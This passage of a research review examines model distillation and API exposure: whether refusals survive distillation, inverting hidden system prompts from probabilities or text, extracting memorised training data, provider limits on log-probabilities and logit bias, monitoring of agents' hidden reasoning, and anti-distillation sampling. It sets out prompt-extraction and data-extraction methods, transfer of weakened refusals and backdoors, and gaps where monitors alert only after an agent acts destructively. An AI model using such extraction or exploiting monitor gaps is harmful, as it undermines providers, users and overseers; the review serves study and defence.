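Anthropic writes, without giving a measurement, that illicitly distilled models are "unlikely to retain" their source's safeguards, and that dangerous capabilities can spread with many protections "stripped out entirely". The Frontier Model Forum, also without a measurement, describes distilled models as keeping strong coding abilities but learning "little, if any" of their source's safety training.

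Published measurements mostly support the claim that safeguards don't transfer to the student automatically, though they usually test whether a student loses refusals it already had, which is a slightly different question. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) took three small chat models that normally refuse harmful requests and distilled larger models of the same families into them, using harmless instructions. The table shows how many harmful requests each student complied with on the test where distillation weakened refusals the most.

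| Student and test | Before | After fine-tuning without a teacher | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters, HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% |
| Gemma, 2 billion, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen, 3 billion, HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% |

For Gemma and Qwen, training on the same harmless data without a teacher did just as much damage, so their loss seems to come from further training in general rather than from distillation. When Budathoki and colleagues removed the special markers that chat models use to separate the user's words from the model's, Gemma and Qwen kept nearly all their refusals on these tests, while Llama still got much worse.

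Students of commercial and frontier models have shown smaller losses in safety. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes an attempt to make small models safer by training them on responses from OpenAI's o1-mini. Attempts to get round the safeguards of one student, Qwen3-8B, succeeded 5.7% of the time before this training and 8.3% after, compared with 3.1% for the teacher. DeepSeek has released smaller Qwen and Llama models trained on the reasoning of its R1 model. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) compared six of them with the models they were built from. The distilled models were 2.2 points less accurate at identifying risky content and scored 1.3 and 4.9 points lower on two measures of refusal.

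The claim that safeguards are "stripped out entirely" is therefore too strong for these students, which kept most of the safeguards they started with. It could be true of a student that starts from a base model with no safety training, or of safeguards such as separate request filters, which can't pass to a student because they aren't part of the model.

Other kinds of safe behaviour can improve or worsen after distillation. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), models distilled from a reasoning teacher agreed with stereotypes 10.5% of the time, compared with 4.9% for ordinary chat models, and gave slightly more toxic answers. But they were much better at protecting private information. When instructed to protect it in one test, they leaked it 5.1% of the time, compared with 22.4% for the chat models. A medical student model in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment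 in Medical LLMs* (2025) gave more unsafe answers than either its teacher or its own base model.

Refusals probably fail to pass to the student for the same reason as backdoors, though this is an inference. A model refuses only when it receives a harmful request, so a distiller who collects solutions to coding problems will see few or no refusals. The student in *DART* (2026) learned to reason like the teacher without learning the teacher's limits. The paper proposes that distillation passes on explicit knowledge of a task more readily than unstated constraints on behaviour.

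A student can inherit weakened safeguards by training on a teacher's harmless answers. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) suppressed the refusals of two open models to varying degrees, had them answer harmless questions and trained fresh copies on the answers. With refusals most strongly suppressed, the Qwen teacher complied with 92% of harmful requests and its student with 60%. A control student, trained on the unaltered model's answers to the same questions, complied with 6%. The Qwen student picked up 61% of its teacher's loss of refusals. The Llama student picked up at most 32%, and almost nothing until its teacher had largely stopped refusing. These students shared their teacher's base model, and each test used only 100 requests.

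Both control students complied with only one or two more requests in 100 than the models they came from, so distillation on harmless data doesn't always erode refusals. But each student trained on text from a copy of itself, which would have changed it less than another model's text.

A distiller who wants safeguards has to train for them, and copying the teacher's safe answers may not be enough. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) trained students on safe responses from DeepSeek-R1, but the students still produced harmful responses. The reasoning behind R1's safe answers often contained risky patterns, such as showing no awareness that a request might be dangerous. Discarding every response with such a pattern would have left only 6.6% of the data. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that, on some prompts, the first sentence of reasoning largely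 determines whether two of R1's students refuse, a weakness they may have learned from R1.

Distillation designed for safety has worked better. *SafeSteer* (2026) made a teacher so cautious that it refused nearly all harmless requests too, and reports that its students gained its safety features without becoming overcautious. Additional safety training also more than made up for the losses in DeepSeek's distilled models, raising their accuracy at identifying risky content to 83.1%, above the 76.2% of the models they were built from.

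## What do outputs reveal about hidden prompts and training data?

Full probabilities can reveal the exact wording of a hidden prompt, and text alone often reveals its general meaning. Text can also reveal training passages that a model has memorised word for word. A short list of probabilities reveals little more about a prompt than a single token does, but it reveals some passages that the model has memorised with a few errors.

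### How a prompt leaves traces in the probabilities

A model computes its next-token probabilities from a hidden vector that depends on all the text so far, including any instructions the user can't see. Suppose an app's hidden prompt tells the model to talk like a pirate. After "The weather today is", *sunny* may still be the most likely word, but the probability of *arr* might rise from one in a billion to one in a million. A user who sees every probability could notice that change, while one who sees only text would probably still get *sunny*.

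In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) looked for traces of earlier words in the predictions of the open model Llama 2. They took 100 Wikipedia passages, replaced one word near the start of each with a synonym, and compared the model's predictions further on. The Kullback–Leibler divergence could fall to zero, because it gives most weight to likely tokens, but the stored probabilities still differed, mostly for unlikely tokens.

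In principle, a model's internal vectors can determine the whole prompt. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) reports reconstructing 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, without error, from the internal vectors of GPT-2 Small. API users don't see those vectors, although full probabilities reveal the last of these vectors up to an unknown matrix (see the section on weights).

### Recovering prompts from probabilities and from text

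Morris and colleagues were the first to recover prompts from a language model's probabilities. They trained a second model, called an inverter, on more than 2 million prompts and the probabilities that Llama 2 produced after each one. Most of the prompts were around 20 words long. When tested on new prompts from the same collection, the inverter recovered 27% exactly from the probabilities of the 7-billion-parameter base model and 23% from those of the chat version.

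Many of the other guesses were close. Token F1 measures how close a guess is by combining the share of its tokens that are in the true prompt with the share of the prompt's tokens that are in the guess. If the prompt is "Name the capital of France" and the guess is "What is the capital of France", four words match, out of five in the prompt and six in the guess. Counting words as tokens, F1 is 2 × 4 / (5 + 6), or 73%. The inverter's average F1 was 78% on the base model and 76% on the chat model.

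The inverter needed nearly the whole distribution to do this. In a smaller test, F1 was 60% with all 32,000 probabilities, 52% with the top 10,000, 39% with the top 1,000 and 22% with the top 100. It was 17% with either the top 10 or only the top one. An inverter can probably score that by writing a typical prompt. The top 1,000 tokens held 98% of the probability on average, so about half of the improvement over 17% came from the other 31,000, which shared the remaining 2%.

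The inverter was also much better at recovering general subjects than personal details. When the researchers put personal information into prompts for the chat model, the inverter got 76% to 84% of countries right, but only 4% to 6% of first names and less than 2% of surnames. It turned a question about John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* into one about J.D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*.

Two later methods improved on this, one by using more probabilities and the other without using any. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues used the probabilities at many successive tokens of an answer instead of only the first, because some parts of a prompt affect the output only later. In one example, the word "afraid" in the prompt became recoverable when the model's answer reached "fear".

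*Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2024) used only text, but collected 64 answers to each prompt. The table compares the methods on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. The first two columns of results are for prompts like those the inverters were trained on. The coding prompts and the conversational requests came from other collections.

| What the inverter saw | Source | Token F1 | Exact | Exact, coding prompts | Exact, conversational requests |
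|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text of one answer | Morris and colleagues | 65% | 0% | – | – |
| Text of 64 answers | Zhang and colleagues | 80% | 21% | 17% | 1% |
| All probabilities for one token | Morris and colleagues | 76% | 23% | 8% | 7% |
| All probabilities for 64 tokens | Nazir and colleagues | 89% | 51% | 61% | 13% |

The full probability distribution for one token revealed more about the hidden prompt than one complete answer did, but 64 answers together revealed about as much as that distribution. Using 256 answers instead of 64 made almost no difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the information in the text adds up until it exceeds what a single distribution holds, and that a pretrained inverter learns more easily from text than from numbers.

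Probabilities kept a large advantage over text when the inverter had them for many tokens, but this also depends on having far more probabilities per token than a top-20 list provides. Nazir and colleagues' method needs about 4,100 per token for this version of Llama 2. None of these studies tested top-20 lists collected over a long answer. Such data would include the answer's text, so it should reveal at least as much as the text alone.

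The text method also helps an outsider because it works better on models the inverter hasn't trained on. When researchers applied inverters trained on Llama 2 to another open model, Mistral 7B Instruct, the text inverter had an F1 of 61% and the probability inverter 38%. Nazir and colleagues think their probability inverter learned to use numerical details specific to Llama 2.

Hidden prompts no longer look safe even when a service returns only text and removes all randomness from it, so that repeated requests get the same answer. Morris and colleagues had concluded that this was the only foolproof protection, but *PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026) works from the text of a single answer and reports better scores than earlier methods on token-based measures. Its aim is slightly different, because it searches for any prompt that would lead to a similar answer, not necessarily the original.

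### Hidden instructions in real apps

Most of these tests used ordinary requests, where the answer contains a lot of information about the request. A provider or app developer is more likely to worry about a system prompt, the standing instructions that apply to every conversation. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) treats recovering requests and recovering system prompts as separate problems, because someone trying to recover another person's request may see only one answer, while an app's customer can collect many answers produced under the same system prompt.

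System prompts have been harder to recover, even with many answers. Zhang and colleagues trained an inverter on system prompts that GPT-3.5 had written for imaginary versions of real ChatGPT apps. The inverter's F1 score was 74% on other prompts written in the same way, but 38% on 29 system prompts from real apps.

Full probabilities helped less with prompts from real apps than with prompts that assign the model a role. Nazir and colleagues compared their inverter with the text method on a collection of each, using Llama 2 Chat. On the role prompts, F1 was 38% with probabilities and 25% with text. On the app prompts, it was 34% and 32%. The researchers think system prompts are harder to recover because developers train chat models not to reveal them.

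A rough version of the prompt may be enough to copy an app. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether each recovered prompt would produce similar outputs to the original, and its answer was yes for 19 of the 29 real apps. They warn that these judgements are noisy, and GPT-4o compared only the prompts, not the behaviour of working apps.

Text can't reveal an instruction that never affects the answers. A system prompt might tell the model to act as a historian until the user types a keyword, and as a technologist after that. Outsiders who don't know the keyword would recover only the historian instruction. They might also fail to recover worked examples in the prompt. Even so, Zhang and colleagues advise developers not to put confidential information in a prompt or rely on the prompt's secrecy to keep others from copying an app.

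### Measuring the risk to training data

A hidden prompt affects every answer, but a passage from the training data usually affects the output only when the preceding text leads up to it. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that outsiders can extract copyrighted text from some commercial models despite their safeguards.

*Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) measures this risk by the number of attempts an attacker would need. An API is (l, b)-inextractable for a set of protected texts if an attacker needs at least 2ᵇ attempts on average to make it produce any given l-token passage from those texts. The most exposed passage takes one attempt if b is 0 and about 1,000 if b is 10.

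To estimate b, they give the model the true text before each token of a passage and record how highly it ranks the actual next token. A token ranked fourth can't have more than a 1 in 4 chance, whatever the sampling settings, because three other tokens are at least as likely. The estimate therefore uses 1/rank as the attacker's chance for any token on the visible list, and the model's ordinary probability for any other token.

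Suppose a passage has four tokens, ranked 1, 1, 2 and 4, with ordinary probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.05. Multiplying the four probabilities gives the chance of producing the whole passage in one attempt.

| Visible probabilities | Chance per attempt | Average attempts | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.011 | 93 | 6.5 |
| Top 2 | 1 × 1 × 1/2 × 0.05 = 0.025 | 40 | 5.3 |
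| Top 4 or more | 1 × 1 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 0.125 | 8 | 3 |

The same formula covers every level of access, from seeing no probabilities to seeing one for every token in the vocabulary. Liu and colleagues applied it to open models so they could choose how many probabilities were visible.

With 20 tokens visible, someone with access to Llama-3.1-8B could extract many ten-token passages of web text in close to one attempt each. Guessing such a passage with the help of a different language model would have taken about 1,000 attempts. Longer passages took more attempts to extract, and larger models required fewer attempts than smaller ones.

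A test with books gives the clearest result on restricting access. About 20% of passages could be extracted from the original Llama model within 2³² (roughly 4 billion) attempts. For a version trained to follow instructions and avoid repeating its training data verbatim, the share fell to 0.4%. Also limiting the visible probabilities reduced it to 0.03%.

These percentages overstate what a real attacker could do, because the calculation assumes someone who already knows the passage and picks the best settings for each token. Few people would make 4 billion requests for one passage. But the benefit of a shorter list may also be smaller than estimated, because a user who can change the sampling settings may be able to raise a token's chance above its ordinary probability without seeing any numbers. With randomness turned off, for example, the top-ranked token appears every time. Liu and colleagues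 recommend limiting those settings too.

They also warn against relying on differential privacy, a training method that adds noise so that outsiders can't tell whether a particular record was in the data. It limits how much one record changes the model, but it doesn't limit how likely the model is to produce a given passage. A famous paragraph may be easy to extract even if removing one copy from the training data would make almost no difference. In their experiments, stricter privacy settings reduced extraction only modestly, especially for short passages. Some passages that weren't in the training data were also easy to produce, so being easy to extract doesn't prove that the model memorised a particular document.

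### Choosing how many probabilities to show

Shortening the list of visible probabilities raises the estimated difficulty of extracting a passage only if one of the passage's tokens falls off the list. If every true token ranks in the top five, the estimate is the same with five visible probabilities as with the whole vocabulary. The easiest passages to extract have tokens ranked at or near the top, so cutting a list from thousands of entries to 20 mostly protects passages that were already hard to extract.

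Chen and Shokri (2026), in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, show why the first few entries in a ranked list of token probabilities matter. They gave models at least 100 tokens of a training document and checked the next ten. For about 90% of the sequences, the models had only partly memorised the continuation, so always choosing the most likely token led to at least one mistake. But the correct token was often in the top 5 or 10. Using the 20 probabilities per token that some commercial APIs have returned, they recovered some continuations in which the most likely token was wrong once or twice. Ordinary text generation had missed these continuations entirely. Their method also required a second model for comparison and a genuine extract from the document as a starting point.

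A top-20 list therefore protects prompts much better than it protects training data. It withholds nearly all of the unlikely tokens that Morris and colleagues' inverter relied on, but still shows many of the near misses that Chen and Shokri used. Returning no probabilities would hide those near misses too, but users could still read any training passage that the model repeats word for word.

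## What do limits on probabilities protect, and what do they cost?

Several of the strongest commercial models no longer return any probabilities. This makes it much harder for outsiders to recover weights or the exact output distribution, but it barely slows someone who wants to distill the model's skills into another model. Customers also lose a measure of the model's confidence, and auditors lose an inexpensive way to check which model a provider is running.

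### What providers return now

The table draws on OpenAI's *Create chat completion* and *Using GPT-6*, Google Cloud's *Generate content with the Gemini API*, Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, and the API documentation of Weights & Biases, a company that hosts open models. Score biasing means adding a number to a token's logit before the softmax to make the token more or less likely to appear.

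| Provider | Log-probabilities | Models | Score biasing | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to 20 tokens per position | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna with reasoning off; never GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol | From −100 to 100, on some models | 25–26 November 2026 |
| Google | 1 to 20 tokens per position | No exceptions listed, but users report none for Gemini 3 | No setting for it | 30 October 2026 |
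| Anthropic, through its OpenAI-compatible interface | None (setting ignored) | Claude models | None (setting ignored) | 7 September 2026 |
| Weights & Biases | Yes, the user sets the number | Hosted open models | Yes | Undated |

OpenAI's lists of log-probabilities have grown longer since 2023, when its guide described up to five tokens, but fewer models return them. OpenAI tells developers to remove the log-probability settings from any request in which a GPT-6 model reasons before it answers. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol can't run with reasoning switched off, so they never return log-probabilities. When Astra came out on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Changelog* listed this among the changes for developers to consider.

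Google's policy is less clear. Its reference lists several settings that Gemini 4 rejects, and log-probabilities aren't among them. But in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, customers reported that log-probabilities had suddenly stopped working for the Gemini 3 and 3.1 previews. Another user, J_Kvt, asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether this was a bug or a decision. The reply was that the system was working as intended and that Gemini 3 models no longer return log-probabilities. J_Kvt could still get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Google Cloud's *Vertex AI release notes* list 16 October 2026 as that model's retirement date.

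### Removing or shortening the list

A customer who receives no probabilities can still estimate them by counting how often each token turns up in repeated answers. After n requests, the typical error in a probability p, as a share of p, is

√[(1 − p) / (n p)]

In the weather example, estimating the probability of *sunny* (0.644) to within 10% takes about 55 requests. *Foggy* (0.032) takes about 3,000, and a token with a probability of one in a million takes about 100 million. These counts cover only one position in one text. Removing probabilities therefore hides the tail of the distribution very well, along with what an outsider can learn mainly from the tail, such as the exact wording of a hidden prompt.

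Limits on probabilities do much less to protect skills. Tramèr and colleagues found that copying simple classifiers took more queries when confidence scores were withheld. Those classifiers then return only a label, but a language model without scores may still return a complete worked solution.

Capping the list of probabilities at 20 tokens protects the weights nearly as well as removing it, provided customers can't bias the scores. Carlini and colleagues note that an outsider can measure a model's hidden size from any fixed set of tokens larger than that size. A list of 20 is far too short for a model with a hidden size of 4,096. The cap also protects hidden prompts and, to a lesser degree, training data. It may not stop hidden traits from passing to a student model, since the student models tested by Dubiński and colleagues picked up a backdoor from lists of 32 tokens.

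Providers have also started to remove control over randomness. GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a custom temperature. Anthropic rejects any temperature below 1 for Claude 4.7 and later models, and treats any value above 1 as 1. Liu and colleagues recommended limits of this kind to protect training data. At a fixed temperature of 1, each token appears only as often as the probability the model assigns to it, although a passage the model has memorized almost perfectly will still appear quickly.

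### Rounding and noise

A provider could still return the list but make its numbers less precise. The effect of rounding depends on whether the provider rounds the probabilities or their logarithms, as the weather example shows.

| Token | Probability | Probability, one decimal | Log-probability, one decimal | Probability that this implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *sunny* | 0.644 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.670 |
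| *cloudy* | 0.237 | 0.2 | −1.4 | 0.247 |
| *windy* | 0.087 | 0.1 | −2.4 | 0.091 |
| *foggy* | 0.032 | 0.0 | −3.4 | 0.033 |

Rounding the probabilities reduces that of *foggy* to zero. Rounding the log-probabilities changes each probability by no more than about 5% of its value, even for a token with a probability of one in a million. In Morris and colleagues' work on hidden prompts, the 31,000 least likely tokens shared about 2% of the probability, an average of 0.00000065 each. Rounding probabilities to three decimals would turn nearly all of these into zeros, while rounding log-probabilities to one decimal would preserve most of the information.

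Light rounding probably wouldn't hide a model's width. Four of the open models that Carlini and colleagues measured successfully ran in a 16-bit number format, which keeps only about three significant digits.

Random noise would have to be fairly large to hide the width, and would then also make the log-probabilities less useful to ordinary users. If a provider added noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each log-probability in the weather example, *cloudy* would appear more likely than *sunny* in about 8% of requests, even though its true probability is less than half as high. If the noise were drawn anew for each reply, averaging 100 replies would reduce it to a tenth.

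Neither measure would do much to stop a student model from learning skills, since students already learn well from sampled text, which is much noisier.

### Restricting score biasing

Customers use score biasing to discourage or encourage particular words. On a help page, OpenAI gives the example of a prompt about making soup, where a strong negative bias against "pot" might lead the model to write "saucepan". In another example, a bias of 5 encourages the word "microwave". If a customer gave the same bias to *foggy* in the weather example, the word's logit would rise from −1 to 4 and its probability from 3% to 83%.

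Carlini and colleagues rebuilt complete logits mainly by exploiting token biases, which OpenAI at the time accepted for up to 300 tokens per request. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response, but in late 2026 OpenAI still documents the same range of biases, from −100 to 100, for models that support the feature. Google's API reference has no such setting.

A provider that wants to protect its model's last layer needs to restrict logit bias even if it returns only text. Carlini and colleagues also studied an API that allowed biasing but returned no log-probabilities, and they count biasing by itself among the features that expose a model. Restricting it doesn't affect what a distiller can learn from ordinary answers or what a model repeats from its training data.

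Honest customers lose relatively little. Many use biasing to force a choice between a few labels, and providers now offer other ways to do that. Google's API, for example, can restrict an answer to one value from a list the customer defines. But a customer who wants to discourage a word without banning it has no equally direct substitute.

### Limiting the number of requests

A rate limit works best against someone who needs an enormous number of answers. The next table applies a limit of 1,000 requests a day to figures from earlier experiments and to the counting example above, assuming one answer per request. The experiments used different models, so only the rough scale matters.

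| What the user is after | Answers needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The general meaning of a hidden prompt | 64 | 1.5 hours |
| A teacher's skill at school mathematics | 2,000 | 2 days |
| A backdoor, passed on through text alone | 3.4 million | 9 years |
| A one-in-a-million probability, to within 10% | 100 million | 274 years |

Limiting access to probabilities strongly protects properties that text reveals slowly, but it barely protects mathematical skill. The student in the mathematics experiment was a copy of the teacher's base model, so a competitor without that base model would need more answers than the experiment used, and still more to copy a wide range of skills. But a competitor can spread requests over many accounts, which a limit on each account won't stop.

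A provider can also limit how many requests for probabilities a user can make, without limiting other requests. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a Gemini user reported hitting a daily maximum for such requests after three calls. A limit that low would make the feature useless for a company that sorts thousands of messages a day or a researcher running a standard test.

According to OpenAI, customers can no longer set the number of answers to a single request when using its newer models. Someone who wants 64 answers to the same prompt has to send it 64 times, which slightly raises the cost of collecting samples. The change doesn't affect a distiller who wants one answer to each of many questions.

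### What customers lose

Probabilities show a customer how close the model came to giving a different answer. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* illustrates this with a restaurant review, "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot", which the model has to classify as positive, negative or neutral. If the model answered *negative* with a probability of 0.98, a company might accept the answer automatically. If it gave the same answer with a probability of 0.50, and *neutral* had 0.45, the company might want a person to read the review, but it couldn't distinguish the two cases from the label alone.

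Without probabilities, the company could ask the same question 100 times and count the answers. This would estimate a probability near 0.5 to within about 5 percentage points, at up to 100 times the cost. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer who lost log-probabilities after moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini asked other users for another way to score confidence. Customers of GPT-6 Luna can still get scores if they turn off its reasoning, so simple classification remains possible at OpenAI, though not with its strongest models.

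Log-probabilities would be less useful from a reasoning model anyway. Suppose a model works through the baker's problem 100 times, and 70 traces reach 26 while 30 contain a mistake and reach 36. After a trace that ends in 36, the model will probably assign that wrong answer a probability close to 1. The customer would still have to repeat the question to discover the split.

Researchers lose ways of measuring models. One of the oldest is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts a given text:

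perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

If a model gives the four tokens of a passage probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.05, its perplexity is about 3.1, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among three equally likely tokens. Liu and colleagues' estimate of how easily outsiders can extract training data also requires the model's probability or rank for each token that actually comes next. Current APIs aren't well suited to these measurements, even with log-probabilities switched on. OpenAI returns log-probabilities for tokens the model writes, but measuring perplexity requires them for text the researcher supplies.

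### What auditors lose

Customers also want to know whether a provider is running the model it advertises, since a smaller or compressed version would be cheaper to run. Suppose a provider replaced the weather model with one that gave *sunny* a probability of 0.60 instead of 0.644. The log-probability would change from −0.44 to −0.51, which a customer could see in a single reply if the numbers were otherwise stable. A customer who saw only the text would need about 500 answers for the difference to reach twice the typical sampling error.

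Users who receive log-probabilities for only 20 tokens can still compare those values for the same prompt over time. They can't run the more powerful signature test that Finlayson and colleagues proposed in 2024, because it requires scores for more tokens than the model has hidden dimensions.

Companies that host open models have the strongest case for returning probabilities. Anyone can download the weights, so the probabilities reveal almost nothing that isn't already public, and a customer can run the same model elsewhere to check that the probabilities match. Outsiders have no copy of a closed model to check against. Comparing its old and new probabilities can show that something has changed, but not that the model was the advertised one to begin with.

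Some providers include information in their replies about what they are running. Google's replies name the model version. OpenAI's chat replies have included a "system fingerprint", a code for the configuration the model runs on, which customers could watch for changes, though OpenAI now marks that field as deprecated. These labels help customers notice announced or accidental changes, but they can't expose a provider that misreports what it runs.

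A provider could satisfy auditors without showing probabilities to everyone. The trusted auditor in Finlayson and colleagues' later proposal would need complete log-probabilities to check. The provider could supply them under a separate agreement and give ordinary customers only text.

### Hidden reasoning and agents that go wrong

Hiding reasoning traces makes models harder to supervise, which matters more as customers let them act on their own. O'Shei objects that customers pay for these tokens and need them to follow what an autonomous system is doing. O'Shei argues that the trace, though not always reliable, is often the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions. Without it, the operator may not notice until the agent has done something destructive.

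According to OpenAI's *Create a model response*, customers can receive the reasoning in encrypted form, which their software can send back with the next request so that the model can continue from it. Customers may therefore have reasoning that contains the warning sign but be unable to read it.

OpenAI defends hiding the traces on safety grounds, and it also does some monitoring itself. The misalignment monitoring it introduced with GPT-6 Astra checks an agent's work for problems and can raise an alert or stop a conversation for review. This partly answers O'Shei's objection, but the checks run alongside the agent's work, so an agent could act before an alert arrives. OpenAI also knows less than the customer about what the agent should be doing, such as whether deleting a database would be a routine cleanup or a disaster for that company.

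A check before each action would address the timing problem. In October 2026, OpenAI added an optional review to its service for building agents, where a model approves or denies certain actions based on the purpose of the conversation and the risk. Customers can also still read the reasoning summary and see which tools the agent tries to use. But they lose any warning that appears in the full trace before it shows up in the summary or a requested action, and O'Shei gives no figures for how often that happens.

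## Can a provider alter its text so that it teaches a student less?

In experiments, providers can alter their text so that students learn less from it. But the best-known method loses most of its effect when the distiller adapts, and the method with the largest reported effect may work mainly by deleting the reasoning.

The provider wants text that serves customers as well as before but makes worse training material. This is difficult because the customer and the distiller receive the same words, and a clear explanation helps both. The provider doesn't choose the student, the questions or the training method, so it can change only its own answers.

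Researchers have tried three ways of altering a teacher model's text so that a student learns less from it. In *Antidistillation Sampling*, Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) change which tokens the teacher picks as it writes. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) let the teacher write normally, then have a second model rewrite its reasoning. In *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) change only the random numbers used in sampling.

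The table shows results on the GSM8K school mathematics problems. Savani and colleagues published most of their results as graphs, so the figures in the first row come from *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), which tested the method on the same models.

| Method | Teacher | Student | Student's score, normal text | Student's score, altered text | Teacher's own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
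| Antidistillation sampling | R1-Distill-Qwen, 7 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 57% | 34% | 87% → 82% |
| Trace rewriting | R1-Distill-Qwen, 7 billion | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 58% | 9% | 89% → 92% |
| Lossless sampling | Qwen3.5, 397 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 73% | 63% | No change for a single account, by design |

### Choosing tokens that make poor lessons

Antidistillation sampling gives a bonus to tokens that would make a student worse at a task if it trained on them. The provider doesn't know which model the distiller will train, so it uses a small model of its own, the proxy, as a stand-in. It makes a second copy of the proxy and shifts the copy's weights by a small amount, ε, in the direction that most harms its performance on the task. Each token's bonus is then

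Δ = [log p(token | worsened copy) − log p(token | proxy)] / ε

The calculation relies on a symmetry. If making the model slightly worse makes a token more likely, then training the model to make that token more likely will also make it slightly worse. The teacher samples from its usual log-probabilities plus λΔ, where the provider chooses λ to set the strength of the defence. In the weather example, if λΔ were 1 for *cloudy* and 0 for the other words, *cloudy* and *sunny* would each have a probability of 0.46.

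Raising the temperature also makes a teacher's text worse for training, but it lowers the teacher's accuracy much more than antidistillation sampling does. Savani and colleagues found that the teacher's accuracy had to fall to 20% before training on high-temperature text left a student worse off than no distillation. With antidistillation sampling, the teacher could still solve 70% of the problems when its text had the same effect on the student.

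The text degrades well before then. One example, from a setting where the teacher scored 82%, has readable reasoning but contains an arithmetic slip and calls the girl in the problem "Stingy Betty" in the answer. At 71%, a trace about a painter's sales repeats the word "fiber" and includes an apology for not being designed to help with painting charges, before giving the correct answer.

The method also slows the teacher down, because the provider has to run both copies of the proxy for every token. Allouah and colleagues found that generation took 2.9 times as long as normal on GSM8K and 3.9 times as long on the harder MATH problems. The right strength, λ, also depends on the proxy. When they replaced a 3-billion-parameter proxy with a 1.5-billion-parameter one and kept λ the same, the teacher's accuracy collapsed to 21%, but lowering λ restored it.

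### Rewriting the reasoning afterwards

Ma and colleagues' best method uses gpt-oss-120b, an open model much larger than the teacher, to rewrite each finished trace. An automated search found the rewriting instruction by testing candidates on proxy students and keeping those that harmed the students most. The winning instruction is to use obscure, formal and densely technical language.

The teacher's score rose because the larger model corrected some of the teacher's mistakes. When the same model was both teacher and rewriter, the teacher scored 88.1% instead of 88.8%, and the student scored 30.2%, compared with 8.6% under the larger rewriter. A provider whose best model is the teacher has no stronger model to use as the rewriter. In the closest test of that case, which used gpt-oss-120b as both teacher and rewriter, the student's score fell from 54.5% to 19.9% and the teacher kept its accuracy.

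These are large drops, but the rewritten traces may not be much use to a customer. Allouah and colleagues examined the GSM8K training data that Ma and colleagues released and found that the median trace had shrunk from 240 words to 2. About 72% of the rewritten traces had five words or fewer.

Two of Ma and colleagues' results fit the suspicion that deletion causes most of the loss in learning. The Llama student scored 5.2% when it trained on final answers alone, not far below its 8.6% with rewritten traces. And when Ma and colleagues told the teacher to write in the same dense style from the start, students learned almost as much as from normal text. They conclude that good reasoning has to be written first and then damaged. The result could equally mean that the difficult vocabulary does little harm.

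The researchers had another model rate the quality of the traces, and it gave the rewritten ones 3.8 out of 5, against 4.0 for the originals. But those ratings cover 150 traces from MATH, not the GSM8K data in which the reasoning had nearly vanished. If a rewritten trace is little more than an answer, a provider could get much the same protection by withholding the trace.

### Giving different accounts the same random numbers

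Diao and colleagues' method targets a distiller who spreads requests over many accounts. Sampling software draws a random number to choose each token. In the weather example, a number below 0.644 could give *sunny*, one between 0.644 and 0.881 *cloudy*, and so on. Normally the software draws new numbers for each request. With this method, the provider sorts questions into groups by meaning and derives the numbers from the question's group and how many questions in that group the account has already asked.

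A customer with one account gets fresh numbers each time, so the answers have the same probabilities as before. But if 100 accounts each ask about the weather in their first question, they might all draw 0.7 and receive *cloudy*, in which case the distiller has paid for 100 answers and learned only as much as from one.

Statistical theory gives a rough idea of the damage. Suppose a distiller has K accounts that each collect T answers. If the answers are independent, the upper bound on the gap between the student's error on its training data and its error on new data shrinks in proportion to 1/√(KT). If every account receives the same answers, the bound shrinks only in proportion to 1/√T, so with 100 accounts it is ten times as large. If the questions fall into N groups, the corresponding term is 1/√(NT), plus an error that depends on how well the questions in each group match. The protection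 therefore weakens as the distiller's questions cover more groups.

The students still learned a good deal from the altered text. Llama had scored 43.6% on GSM8K before training, so it got 64% of the gain that ordinary answers would have given it. Across five combinations of student and test, one of which used a programming test, students got between 56% and 81% of the gain from ordinary answers.

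The test also suited the defence, because the training set contained ten versions of every question with the same meaning. A distiller with a more varied set would have fewer near-duplicates and so would lose less. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that the method may work less well against someone copying a broad range of skills, and that a distiller might work around the grouping. They also note that honest researchers who test a model from many accounts would get less varied answers, so they would need a separate form of access.

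### Can readers tell?

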